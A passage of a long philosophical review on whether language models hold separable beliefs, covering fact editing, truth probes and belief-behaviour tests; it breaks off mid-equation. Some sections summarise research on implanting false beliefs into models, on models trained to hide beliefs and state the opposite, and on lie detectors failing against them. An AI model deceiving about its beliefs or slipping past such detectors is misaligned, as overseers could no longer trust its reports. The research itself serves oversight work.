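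Ramsey and colleagues could leave such doubts open because they claimed only that *if* human memory works like this, then beliefs do not exist. Language models have since removed the doubt about size. They also have a kind of short-term memory, because a transformer can consult the keys and values of earlier tokens, and a user can give the model a single fact without changing any weights. It is still an open question whether large trained networks lack separate beliefs, as the small ones seemed to.

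### Where the separate beliefs might be

Ramsey and colleagues considered three proposals for finding the beliefs. One was that the network has a hidden code, like the one a word processor uses for its scattered sentences. They conceded that discovering such a code would leave their case "seriously undermined", so their argument depends on what later researchers find inside networks.

Other critics proposed that the belief is the pattern of activation that a statement produces. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 0.21, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each statement has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these patterns do not last as beliefs do. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, while also holding thousands of other beliefs, but a network has only one pattern of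 activation at a time.

The critics could then say that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that dispositions last, but denied that they can act separately. They saw no way for Network A's disposition to respond to one statement to be active while its disposition to respond to another is inactive, because the same weights underlie both.

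Egan thinks these replies demand too much, because the same kind of state need not serve as both a standing belief and an occurrent one. Standing beliefs may be states of the weights, and occurrent beliefs may be states of the current activations. Theories that describe the mind as a conventional computer don't meet this demand either, because they cannot give every standing belief its own stored symbol.

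Egan's main objection is to an earlier step. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that a proposition's representation has no causal role because it has no part of the network to itself. This follows only if scattered representations cannot cause anything, which they never argue. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists treat it as one item with a distinct effect, although its chemical structure may have no distinct role in biochemical theory.

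Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, challenged the same step with a working counterexample. They took Ramsey and colleagues to assume that activating the units and connections that encode one representation also activates every other representation encoded in them. The counterexample, as Egan describes it, is a very simple network that stores representations in a distributed way but still lets someone add or delete a single one. They concluded that folk psychology and connectionism are complementary theories with different limitations.

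A defender of the 1990 argument can answer that nothing in such a network is both really discrete and really distributed. Even so, Egan and the counterexample together defeat the claim that shared weights rule out separate beliefs, though they don't show that any large network has them. Showing that requires changing one fact in a trained model and seeing what else changes.

### Changing one fact

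In an influential early study from 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Budding (2025) examines their work from a philosopher's perspective in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* Using a procedure called causal tracing, Meng and colleagues corrupted the model's activations until it no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original values a few at a time until the answer came back. Activations in the MLP layers, which process each token position separately, were especially important, and the researchers proposed that certain middle layers store facts.

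On their account an MLP layer works like a lookup table. A vector *k*, the key, stands for the subject, and the layer's weight matrix *W* turns it into a value *v* that carries properties of the subject, such as its location. Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), adds to *W* a matrix made from just two vectors *a* and *b*:

*W*′ = *W* + *ab*ᵀ, so that *W*′*k* = *Wk* + *a*(*b·k*).

The method sets *b* so that *b·k* is large when *k* is the key for the Eiffel Tower and small for most other subjects. It sets *a* so that the Eiffel Tower's key now produces the value for Rome. Almost every number in the matrix can change, but the output changes noticeably only for keys that resemble the Eiffel Tower's. A change can therefore be spread across the matrix and still be separate in its effects, a combination that Ramsey and colleagues had thought was impossible in Network A.

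The edits usually carried over to paraphrases of the original sentence and usually left unrelated facts unchanged. In one of Budding's examples, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin wrote that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues challenged the explanation by finding that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where causal tracing had located the fact. Where a fact seems to be stored is therefore a poor guide to where it can be changed. A successful edit also does not show that the editor found the original, because the edit might only cover it, as a new price sticker covers an old price. Budding suggests that a fact may also be spread over several layers that do similar work, in which case causal tracing would find only part of it.

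It is harder to decide how much else an edit should change. Egan points out that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can call him. Ramsey and colleagues likewise allow that one new belief often brings others with it. An edit can therefore fail by changing too much or too little. If an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome also changed where the model placed the Colosseum, the two facts would not be separate. But if the model said that the tower is in Rome and still gave its country as France, the edit would have changed a sentence the model produces without giving it a new belief.

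Ripple-effect tests, such as those Roi Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, check for the second failure with questions about simple consequences of an edit. Slocum, Minder and colleagues went further in *Believe It or Not* (2025) and examined how deeply a model believes an implanted fact.

### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

Slocum and colleagues count a belief as deep if the model uses it in related contexts, sticks to it under scrutiny and represents it internally the way it represents genuine knowledge. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model used this belief in related contexts, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate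 a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

They compared three methods for implanting false facts. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief. Persuasive instructions at the start of the conversation did better. The model applied the false fact even to loosely related questions, but it often gave the fact up when challenged. The third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook pages, that treat the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Models trained this way applied most of the facts widely. They mostly kept the facts even when told that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, and they argued back when a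 second model pointed out contradictions.

One exception is a model trained on the inverse cube law, which used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. The model thus appears to have two states for one proposition, and the task determines which one governs its answer. Ramsey and colleagues consider something similar perfectly possible for Henry, who believes that the keys are in the refrigerator but keeps searching the bedroom. Henry's belief just doesn't affect his search, though, whereas the model seems to have accepted the law in one setting and rejected it in another. This fits badly with the everyday notion of a single belief that is either there or not.

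For each fact they implanted, Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it is true, with background and consequences, because a lone claim leaves too much open. For example, the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law leaves open whether the length of a year changes. The method that worked best therefore added a cluster of beliefs. This doesn't refute modularity, since Ramsey and colleagues never denied that a belief needs a background, but it is very different from inserting one sentence into a store of sentences.

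*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) tested the effects of implanting beliefs in models from *AuditBench*, a collection of models that researchers have trained to have unusual habits. Ordinary training on invented facts made these models more likely to believe in other made-up entities, such as a fictitious Orrenhaus Labs. The paper also tested grafting, which trains the version of the model that existed before it became an assistant and then transfers the change to the assistant. Grafted models believed in the made-up entities 30 to 46 percentage points less often than models that received the same training as finished assistants. Part of the spillover therefore came from the method of implanting and was avoidable.

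Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found a spillover into conduct. They trained versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to assert one false fact each, using 12 facts about current events for which the model strongly preferred the truth. All the trained versions asserted the falsehood. To see whether the true fact survived underneath, the researchers used a probe that scores how true the model represents a statement as being, and calculated

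surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / *σ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated text. They then asked the models questions that had nothing to do with the implanted facts. The higher the surviving belief in the truth, the more often a model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers. The correlation across facts was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another, though a fact about Pluto did not fit the pattern.

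The researchers also compared two ways of teaching a model the same falsehood. One used training examples from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other used examples from a model that had read a coherent description of a world where it was true. The second method produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and the trained model usually represented the false version as the truer one.

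Training on one fact altered unrelated behaviour, but the damage was greatest where the old belief survived and smallest where the new one had replaced it. The unrelated changes seem to come from teaching a model to say what it does not believe, which might change a person's conduct too. If so, a belief can be replaced with comparatively little harm, and the changes are weaker evidence against separate beliefs than they first appear. However, this evidence is a correlation over a dozen facts, and it depends on the probe measuring what the model takes to be true.

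### One cause behind many phrasings

Being able to change a fact in a model does not show whether one internal state corresponds to it. The model might have memorised a separate answer for every way of asking where the Eiffel Tower is. Budding uses an idea from the philosopher Martin Davies to distinguish such memorisation from something closer to knowledge.

Davies described tacit knowledge in 1990 as a middle case between having a rule written down inside the system and merely behaving as the rule predicts. A network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs may fit both the rule that cats have pointed ears and the rule that cats have slit pupils. Its correct answers alone do not show which rule, if either, describes its mechanism. To have tacit knowledge of a fact, the network needs what Davies calls a causal common factor, a single internal mechanism that leads from all the inputs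 concerning that fact to their outputs.

Interventions can show whether a single belief is a separate part of the network. If one mechanism connects every question about the Eiffel Tower's location to "Paris", altering it should change all of those answers together. If the network has memorised the answer to each question separately, altering the mechanism for one question should change only that answer.

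Davies thought that networks with distributed representations could not meet this standard, because a common mechanism needs its inputs to share some property, and the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns do not have to be identical. Language models place words with similar meanings close together in their vector space, and this closeness may be enough for the same mechanism to process them. Budding treats the ROME results as preliminary evidence that this happens, because edits made with one sentence carried over to its paraphrases.

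Ramsey and colleagues argued in 1990 that no distinct state of a distributed network represents a particular proposition. A causal common factor comes close to being such a state, which answers part of their argument, but only within one network. Budding's argument doesn't show that two models that both place the tower in Paris have the same kind of common factor, so it is still unclear what models with the same belief share.

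The finding by Hase and colleagues also limits what the evidence can show. If edits in several places all carry over to paraphrases, each place may lie on a path that the paraphrases share, and none of them need be where the model stores the fact. The model could also use that path for facts about the Eiffel Tower in general, not specifically for its location. A stricter test would check that the model still gives the same height and architect for the tower after its location is edited. Budding also leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense. Some philosophers deny that tacit states are beliefs, because these states operate only in special circumstances, such as forming sentences, while a belief is available for many purposes.

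The clearest evidence for something like the hidden code comes from grammar. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, reviews research in which small parts of a model, from single neurons to attention heads, help cause how it handles a single grammatical construct. Boleda calls such coding near-symbolic and says the non-linear functions inside networks make it possible. The function *s* in Network A can be one of these. Its output varies smoothly when the input is near zero but becomes almost a yes or a no when the input is large in either direction, so networks like A always had the means to behave in a nearly discrete way. But grammar is highly regular, and a model that treats plural subjects discretely may not treat facts about cake tins or football transfers the same way.

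### Telling which fact was active

Clouseau's case requires that beliefs be stored separately and that we can tell which one was used. The best interpretability evidence on the second point is the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced in 2025, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin.

Ramsey and colleagues had already noted that if one unit in a network stands for one property and another unit for a second, a strong connection between them can represent the proposition that whatever has the first property has the second. They set such networks aside because their argument concerned networks whose units have no clear meaning. Features can have clear meanings even where individual units do not. Beckmann and Queloz therefore locate a model's grasp of facts in the connections between features, such as the one between the features for Michael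 Jordan and basketball.

The answer then depends on whether the features have the meanings that researchers give them. Beckmann and Queloz describe two checks that the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet passed. The feature responded to the bridge in many forms, including photographs and phrases in other languages. It also activated most strongly only for that bridge; otherwise, it might have been a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general.

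On this reading, the Dallas circuit contains two stored facts. The connection from the Dallas features to the Texas features corresponds to the belief that Dallas is in Texas. The connections from the features for Texas and "capital" to those that favour "Austin" correspond to the belief that Austin is the Texan capital. When the researchers swapped in the California features without changing the weights, the model answered "Sacramento". It still had what it had learned about Austin, but it used what it had learned about Sacramento instead. So it makes sense to say that one stored proposition was active while another was not, and an experiment can test this, although Ramsey and colleagues had said that nobody could make sense of that distinction in a distributed network.

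The swap in this experiment replaced one place with another, so it shows most directly that later steps use those features to identify the state, and only indirectly that the model was using the proposition that Dallas is in Texas. The shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin also contributed to the answer. Everyday psychology can accommodate this, since Clouseau too may have relied on both of his beliefs. But when many routes each contribute a little, which belief the model used will often be a matter of degree. Beckmann and Queloz think such mixtures are typical of language models, which run sophisticated and crude mechanisms side by side.

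Circuits as clear as this one are also the exception, and researchers dispute whether learned features are the right units. One well-understood circuit shows that the question can make sense in a trained network, but not that it usually has a clear answer.

### How much of modularity survives

Modularity is best supported for states active during a single pass through the network. In favourable cases, researchers can identify a feature, check what it responds to, replace it and predict how the answer will change. Such a state is meaningful and has its own effects, which is most of what Ramsey and colleagues said networks would lack. But it is momentary, so it can be at most an occurrent belief.

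The case that facts stored in the weights are separate parts of the network is weaker. Researchers can change one such fact and leave most others in place. Nothing about Network A suggested that this would be possible. But they cannot reliably tell where the fact was stored, whether the edit removed it or only overrode it, or whether the model has one version of it or several for different tasks. The more deeply a method implants a fact, the more surrounding material it seems to need. Standing beliefs in language models are therefore partly separable, more in their effects than in their location.

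Facts that a user supplies in conversation are the easiest to separate, because anyone can delete the sentence that states them and run the model again. However, that sentence is not itself a belief, and the prompted models that Slocum and colleagues tested often abandoned such facts under pressure.

The everyday concept of belief can still hold given these findings if "separate" is understood as Egan understands it. In Egan's sense, a belief is separate if it can be gained, lost and affect behavior independently of other beliefs, and it does not need its own location in the network. The assumption that beliefs are separate still needs some revision, because the degree of separateness has been found to vary between facts and between tasks.

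For safety work, this makes it easier to show that a model used a fact than to show that it no longer has it. If a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge and the model then fails every direct question about it, the developer may have changed only the state the model uses to answer direct questions.

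## Whether the network marks what it takes to be true

A network could have a separate state for every claim and still believe none of them. Language models represent claims from all the text they process, including novels, lies, exam questions and quotations. If a model believes some of these claims, something inside it should distinguish those claims from the others.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a possible internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or with some degree of confidence. The model would use this tag, along with other information, to work out its output. They accept that many theories of belief require no such tag, but they look for one because a language model's internals provide better evidence than its behavior. Researchers can read and change every number in the model, but they can't find out what it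 believes by offering it bets, as economists do with people, because it can't collect its winnings.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about matters the model is in a position to know. A researcher can test this by collecting statements with settled answers, reading the state with a probe and counting the correct readings. If the probe gives degrees of confidence, the researcher can use the Brier score, which penalises a confidence of *x* by (1 − *x*)² when the statement is true and by *x*² when it is false. Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help to explain why the model performs well. Requiring only reasonable beliefs would be fairer, since a model that a developer trained on falsehoods could have reasonable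 beliefs that are false, but reasonableness is much harder to test.

Coherence requires the readings to fit together. Rephrasing a sentence should not change its reading, a sentence and its negation should get opposite readings, and the method should work on combined sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A researcher can test this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's confidence that it is even and its confidence that it is odd should add up to one.

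Uniformity requires the same kind of state, decoded in the same way, across subjects. Researchers can test this by training a probe on one subject, such as cities, and trying it on another, such as numbers. Without uniformity, a probe that works on questions with known answers cannot be relied on for the questions people most want to ask. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement because it concerns what makes a state useful to the people studying it.

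To meet the use requirement, the model must rely on the state as it would on a belief. In one of their examples, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. A researcher shifts the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it was using the state. Tests across many tasks are much harder to design.

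### The early search, 2023 to 2024

The first of these probes relied on accuracy alone. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reasoned that a model must register falsehood to predict text well. For example, a text that says the sun orbits the Earth is likely to go on to call this a misconception. They wrote or collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics and recorded the activations of two models with about seven billion parameters each. They trained their probe, a small neural network, on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its accuracy averaged 71 to 83 per cent, depending on the model. Asking one of the models directly worked little better than guessing.

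The sentences used for the original probe contained almost no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probe for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested it on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83 per cent to 37–41 per cent, which is below chance. They then trained new probes on the original version of every test sentence and on 550 negated sentences about companies, but accuracy on negated facts still reached only 53 to 60 per cent. The probes had evidently learned something that accompanied truth in the training sentences but stopped doing so when the word "not" was added.

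Probes trained only for coherence did no better. Collin Burns and colleagues had devised a method that trains a probe, without labels, to give a sentence and its negation two values that add up to one and lie far apart. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on simple sentences, its accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. The probe had usually learned to give values near one to sentences without a negation and values near zero to sentences with one. These values are consistent for each pair but don't indicate which sentence is true.

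Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler statements and a simpler probe. They worked with Meta's LLaMA-2 models, and took as the truth direction the difference between the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones:

*θ* = *μ*(true) − *μ*(false).

Probes trained on comparisons between numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate at classifying statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false in the two larger models, which have 13 and 70 billion parameters. This is good evidence of uniformity across two very different subjects.

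They also intervened. They gave the model a statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:", and recorded the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". They then added *θ* to the activations for false statements and calculated

effect = (score after − score before) / (average score of true statements − average score of false statements).

An effect of 0 means that the change did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. One direction was taken from sentences about cities and their negations. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding it to false statements had an effect of 0.85, and subtracting it from true statements had an effect of 0.97 towards "FALSE".

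Marks and Tegmark tested whether the direction tracks probable text rather than truth. They point out that the more probable version of a negated sentence is often false. For example, the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Probes they trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true sentences of this kind from false ones, so the models represent more than likelihood. The interventions are less clear, because a direction can evidently change whether a model treats a statement as true without representing truth. Adding the direction for likely text also made a model treat false Spanish statements as true, with an effect of 0.70. This may be because truth and probability are closely correlated in those statements, but Marks and Tegmark list the result among their open questions.

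### Why negation defeated the probes

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They approximated the activation vector *a* for a statement as

*a* ≈ *μ* + *τt*_G + *τpt*_P.

Here *μ* is the average activation for the topic. The number *τ* is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if false, and *p* is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if negated. The vector *t*_G, a general truth direction, points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The vector *t*_P points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

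Suppose activations have only two dimensions, *t*_G is (1, 0) and *t*_P is (0, 2). A probe trained only on affirmative sentences compares the average for truths, (1, 2), with the average for falsehoods, (−1, −2), and learns the direction (1, 2). A probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences learns the direction (1, 0), because the *t*_P terms cancel. Each probe takes the dot product of an activation and its direction, and classifies the sentence as true if the result is positive.

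| Sentence | *τ* | *p* | Activation minus *μ* | Affirmative-only probe | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5, true | 1, true |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5, false | −1, false |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3, false | 1, true |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3, true | −1, false |

The affirmative-only probe gets both negated sentences wrong. In general, it gives a true negation the score |*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|², so it fails whenever *t*_P is longer than *t*_G. If the two are equally long, the score is zero and the probe cannot separate true negations from false ones.

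Bürger and colleagues fitted the formula to activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, using six topics in affirmative and negated form. Two dimensions captured more than 60 per cent of the variation related to truth, and adding sentences with "and" or "or" did not produce a significant third dimension. A classifier built on the general direction was 94 per cent accurate on new topics but only 75 per cent on the "and" and "or" sentences. They also tested it on replies the model gave in role-play, for example as an estate agent with a reason to conceal termites. It separated clear lies from clear truths in these replies with 95 per cent accuracy (93.8 per cent in later slides for *Truth is Universal*), compared with 79 per cent for a standard probe.

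In the formula, the product *τp* is +1 for both sentences in the table that pair Paris with France and −1 for both that pair it with Spain. So in sentences this simple, *t*_P could just register whether the two names belong together, whatever the sentence says about them, rather than a second kind of truth. Marks and Tegmark had already suggested that models have a feature for such "close association". A network would need this information before it could compute the effect of "not".

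### What probing has added since 2025

If that description is right, *t*_P should dominate early in the network and *t*_G later. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this pattern when they trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, *t*_P explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and *t*_G about 10 per cent. Around this depth, probes trained on affirmative sentences ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards, as the formula predicts. The two directions explained equal shares at layer 12, the layer the 2024 study examined in an earlier Llama model. By the middle layers *t*_G dominated, and probes trained on affirmative sentences also worked on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing.

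Capability seems to matter as well as depth. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), truth directions stay consistent under negation only in more capable models, so some of the early failures may have come from the models rather than the probes. A single direction can also leave information out. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, one truth axis ranked a randomly chosen truth above a randomly chosen falsehood with probability 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a probe that could use the whole activation.

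Recent work has cast the most doubt on uniformity. Poulis and colleagues gave models arithmetic to check, along with sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Truth directions for these tasks appeared later in the network than those for simple facts, and probes trained on simple facts did not transfer well. Merely instructing the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction. Poulis and colleagues consider truth directions reliable mainly when the model can recall the answer, and not when it has to compute and store intermediate results. Herrmann and Levinstein had partly allowed for this. A method that switched between layers could still be uniform, they argued, if researchers knew which layer to read for which kind of sentence, but nobody yet knows this for sentences in general.

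Most of these probes have only two verdicts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a model may have no information about a claim, in which case a two-way probe must still put it on one side or the other. They define three cases using the support that the model's stored knowledge *K* gives to a statement *φ*:

- true, if P(*φ* | *K*) reaches a threshold *ζ*;
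- false, if P(not-*φ* | *K*) reaches a threshold *ξ*;
- neither, if both fall short.

They trained a separate probe for each of the three cases. The probes read every token, because the usual practice of reading only the last one assumes that the model still represents its judgment there. Across 16 open models, they found a third signal distinct from those for true and false. They also found that the signals for truth and falsehood are not simple opposites, so a low score for truth is not the same as a high score for falsehood.

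The third signal may reflect invented names rather than suspended judgement. The statements in the third class contain such names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so a probe could succeed on them by detecting words absent from the model's training data. A better test would use common words in statements whose truth is unknowable, such as "The number of stars is even". Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, address the same problem by measuring how far a probe's boundary between true and not true moves when researchers relabel the statements that are neither. A boundary that moves a long way depends heavily on the researchers' own definition of truth.

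### What else a successful probe might be tracking

Williams and colleagues note that accuracy figures cannot settle what makes a state represent cats rather than, say, cat-shaped things. The problem is unusually hard for truth because researchers can label only statements that nobody disputes, and an undisputed truth is usually also widely believed, easy to look up and printed in textbooks. Levinstein and Herrmann list about a dozen such properties, and a probe for almost any of them would have scored well. Adding negated sentences does not help, since nearly everyone also believes that Paris is not in Spain.

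*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides some evidence against the simplest version of the "widely believed" reading. It describes a probe for falsehoods that people of a past era believed, and that probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's. However, past beliefs are not the same as what most people believe now, and the paper warns that its truth probe may still track coherence or likelihood.

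A probe for belief should track what the model judges to be true, even when the model is wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applied truth probes to models' own answers. The readings did not always match whether an answer was correct, but they helped predict whether the model would retract it. These findings make the probes better candidates for detecting belief, even though the mismatches make them less reliable for detecting truth.

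A probe can also mislead by extracting information that the model itself treats differently. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he believes the opposite and buys shares based on his own predictions.

A probe meant to detect truth may also pick up the answer that the situation calls for. In ordinary training examples, the model's task is to answer correctly, so the truth and the required answer coincide. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe fitted only on such examples cannot tell the two apart. When the training set also included examples where the two differed, a probe recovered the truth perfectly in the final layer of the main model tested. The truth signal had therefore been present when the first probe missed it and learned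 the required answer instead.

Two recent evaluations suggest that this is a common fault. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers by the same character. Lennart Bürger, who led the 2024 work on the truth subspace, co-wrote the paper. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and state the opposite, and confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models simply prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what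 a model believes. That also weakens conclusions about implanted facts that rely on this kind of probe, such as the finding that a model keeps a true belief after being trained to assert a false one.

### Belief and acceptance

Even much better training data would not rule out the possibility that a network's internal state is acceptance rather than belief. Friedman and Duede take the idea of acceptance from the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on. A lawyer, for example, can accept that a client is innocent without believing it. What a person accepts can also be accurate and concern any subject, so a state could meet all four standards for belief and still be acceptance.

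To separate these readings, researchers would need cases in which they predict different results:

| What the probe may track | Cases that would reveal it | Result in favour |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement | Questions the model reliably gets wrong | The reading follows the model's error |
| What most people believe | Popular errors that the model can correct | The reading follows popular opinion |
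| Plausible wording | Odd-sounding truths and natural-sounding falsehoods | The reading follows the probability of the text |
| The answer the task calls for | Tasks that require a false answer | The reading follows the task |
| Acceptance | The same claim and evidence with different stakes | The reading changes with the stakes |

A researcher could test whether a model believes a claim or only accepts it for the task at hand. Suppose the model is helping to plan a dinner and has a note from the baker saying that the cake contains no nuts. The researcher independently varies how reliable the baker is, whether a guest has a severe nut allergy, and whether the model is instructed to assume for planning purposes that the note is correct. The researcher then uses a probe to measure the model's internal state for "The cake contains no nuts". If that state is a belief, the reading should rise with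 the baker's reliability but not change with the allergy or the instruction. If it is acceptance, the allergy should lower the reading and the instruction should raise it. The researcher must also check that the allergy makes the model more cautious about serving the cake. Otherwise, an unchanged reading might only mean that the allergy had no effect on the model.

Even a clear shift would not settle whether the state is a belief. Some philosophers, including Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, hold that a person's beliefs are fragmented and that the person draws on different fragments in different situations. On their view, a belief might differ between the two dinners. The instruction is then the more informative part of the experiment, because being told to assume something is no evidence that it is true. A state that rises with the instruction but hardly responds to the baker's reliability would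 be hard to call a belief on any view. Friedman and Duede consider designing a suitable dataset for such tests a research task in itself.

### One notion, several signals

Friedman and Duede suggest that if the model had a whole truth direction it hardly used, that would be a significant difference from human minds. The layer-by-layer results make the difference look smaller. If *t*_P represents whether two names belong together, it is an intermediate step towards a judgement, and people also need to know where Paris is before they can tell whether a denial about its location is true. The third signal also fits the ordinary concept of belief, which has always allowed that someone may have no opinion.

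The failures of uniformity are a more serious problem, but mainly for measurement. Everyday talk of belief requires that a believer take some claims to be true, but not that a remembered fact and a sum worked out on the spot carry the same mark in the same place. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model which tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though no single belief-like representation. Such a model would require revising any theory that makes the single representation essential to belief, but not the everyday concept.

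The researchers' own notion of a "truth signal" does need dividing. The term has covered the match between two names, the general direction that still works for negated statements, the absence of information and the answer that a task requires, and it may cover acceptance too. When memory was divided, both halves were still memory, but most of these signals are not belief of any kind. The general direction is the best candidate for belief. For simple facts that a model can recall, it is accurate, reasonably coherent and able to change the model's verdicts, so models do mark such claims as true in at least a thin sense. Nobody has yet shown that a model believes the claims it marks this way, rather than just treating them as settled for the task at hand.

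## Whether beliefs guide what a model does

Someone who believes it will rain may take an umbrella, cancel a picnic and refuse to bet on sunshine. The concept of belief is useful largely because a single belief can help explain such different actions. A state that affected only a model's judgments about whether sentences are true would not help explain the rest of its behavior, even if those judgments were accurate.

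Researchers have used two methods to test whether beliefs guide what a model does. Some infer a belief from part of a model's behaviour and check whether it predicts the rest. This has worked well for strong models. Others decode information from a model's activations and check whether the model acts on it. They have mostly found gaps between the information decoded and what the model does.

### One number behind sixteen answers

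Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the models judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly on the werewolves' side, and judged whether a particular player was one of them. In the third, they read a description of a social-science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

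Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these was a plain question, and the rest specified a minimum probability for acting, the terms of a bet, or how bad one kind of error was compared with another.

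Smolin and Wilder's hypothesis is that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief in the event. For each decision *j*,

logit Pr(*aⱼ* = 1 | *z*) = *αⱼ* + *βⱼ* logit(*z*), where logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Here *aⱼ* = 1 means that the model acts, for example by screening the patient. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, so the log-odds of acting rise linearly with the log-odds of *z*. *αⱼ* measures how readily the model acts on that prompt regardless of the case, and *βⱼ*, which must be positive, measures how sharply its choices depend on *z*. To put *z* on the scale of probabilities, Smolin and Wilder assume that the model's numerical estimates scatter around it. They also assume that the answers to a case are independent given *z*, so the predictions would suffer if the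 answers were correlated for some other reason.

Smolin and Wilder fitted *α* and *β* on one set of cases. For each new case, they estimated *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then estimated *z* from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases put in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. Predictions for strong models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 across the three domains, and those for weak models scored far lower. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the other answers combined.

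Good predictions of this kind might come from learning each prompt's quirks. Smolin and Wilder therefore also fitted the formula on two domains, or two ways of framing a decision, and tested it on the third. Predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones.

### A bet at two to one

One of the prompts offers a bet that pays 2 points if the patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point if not. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected gain is

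2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1,

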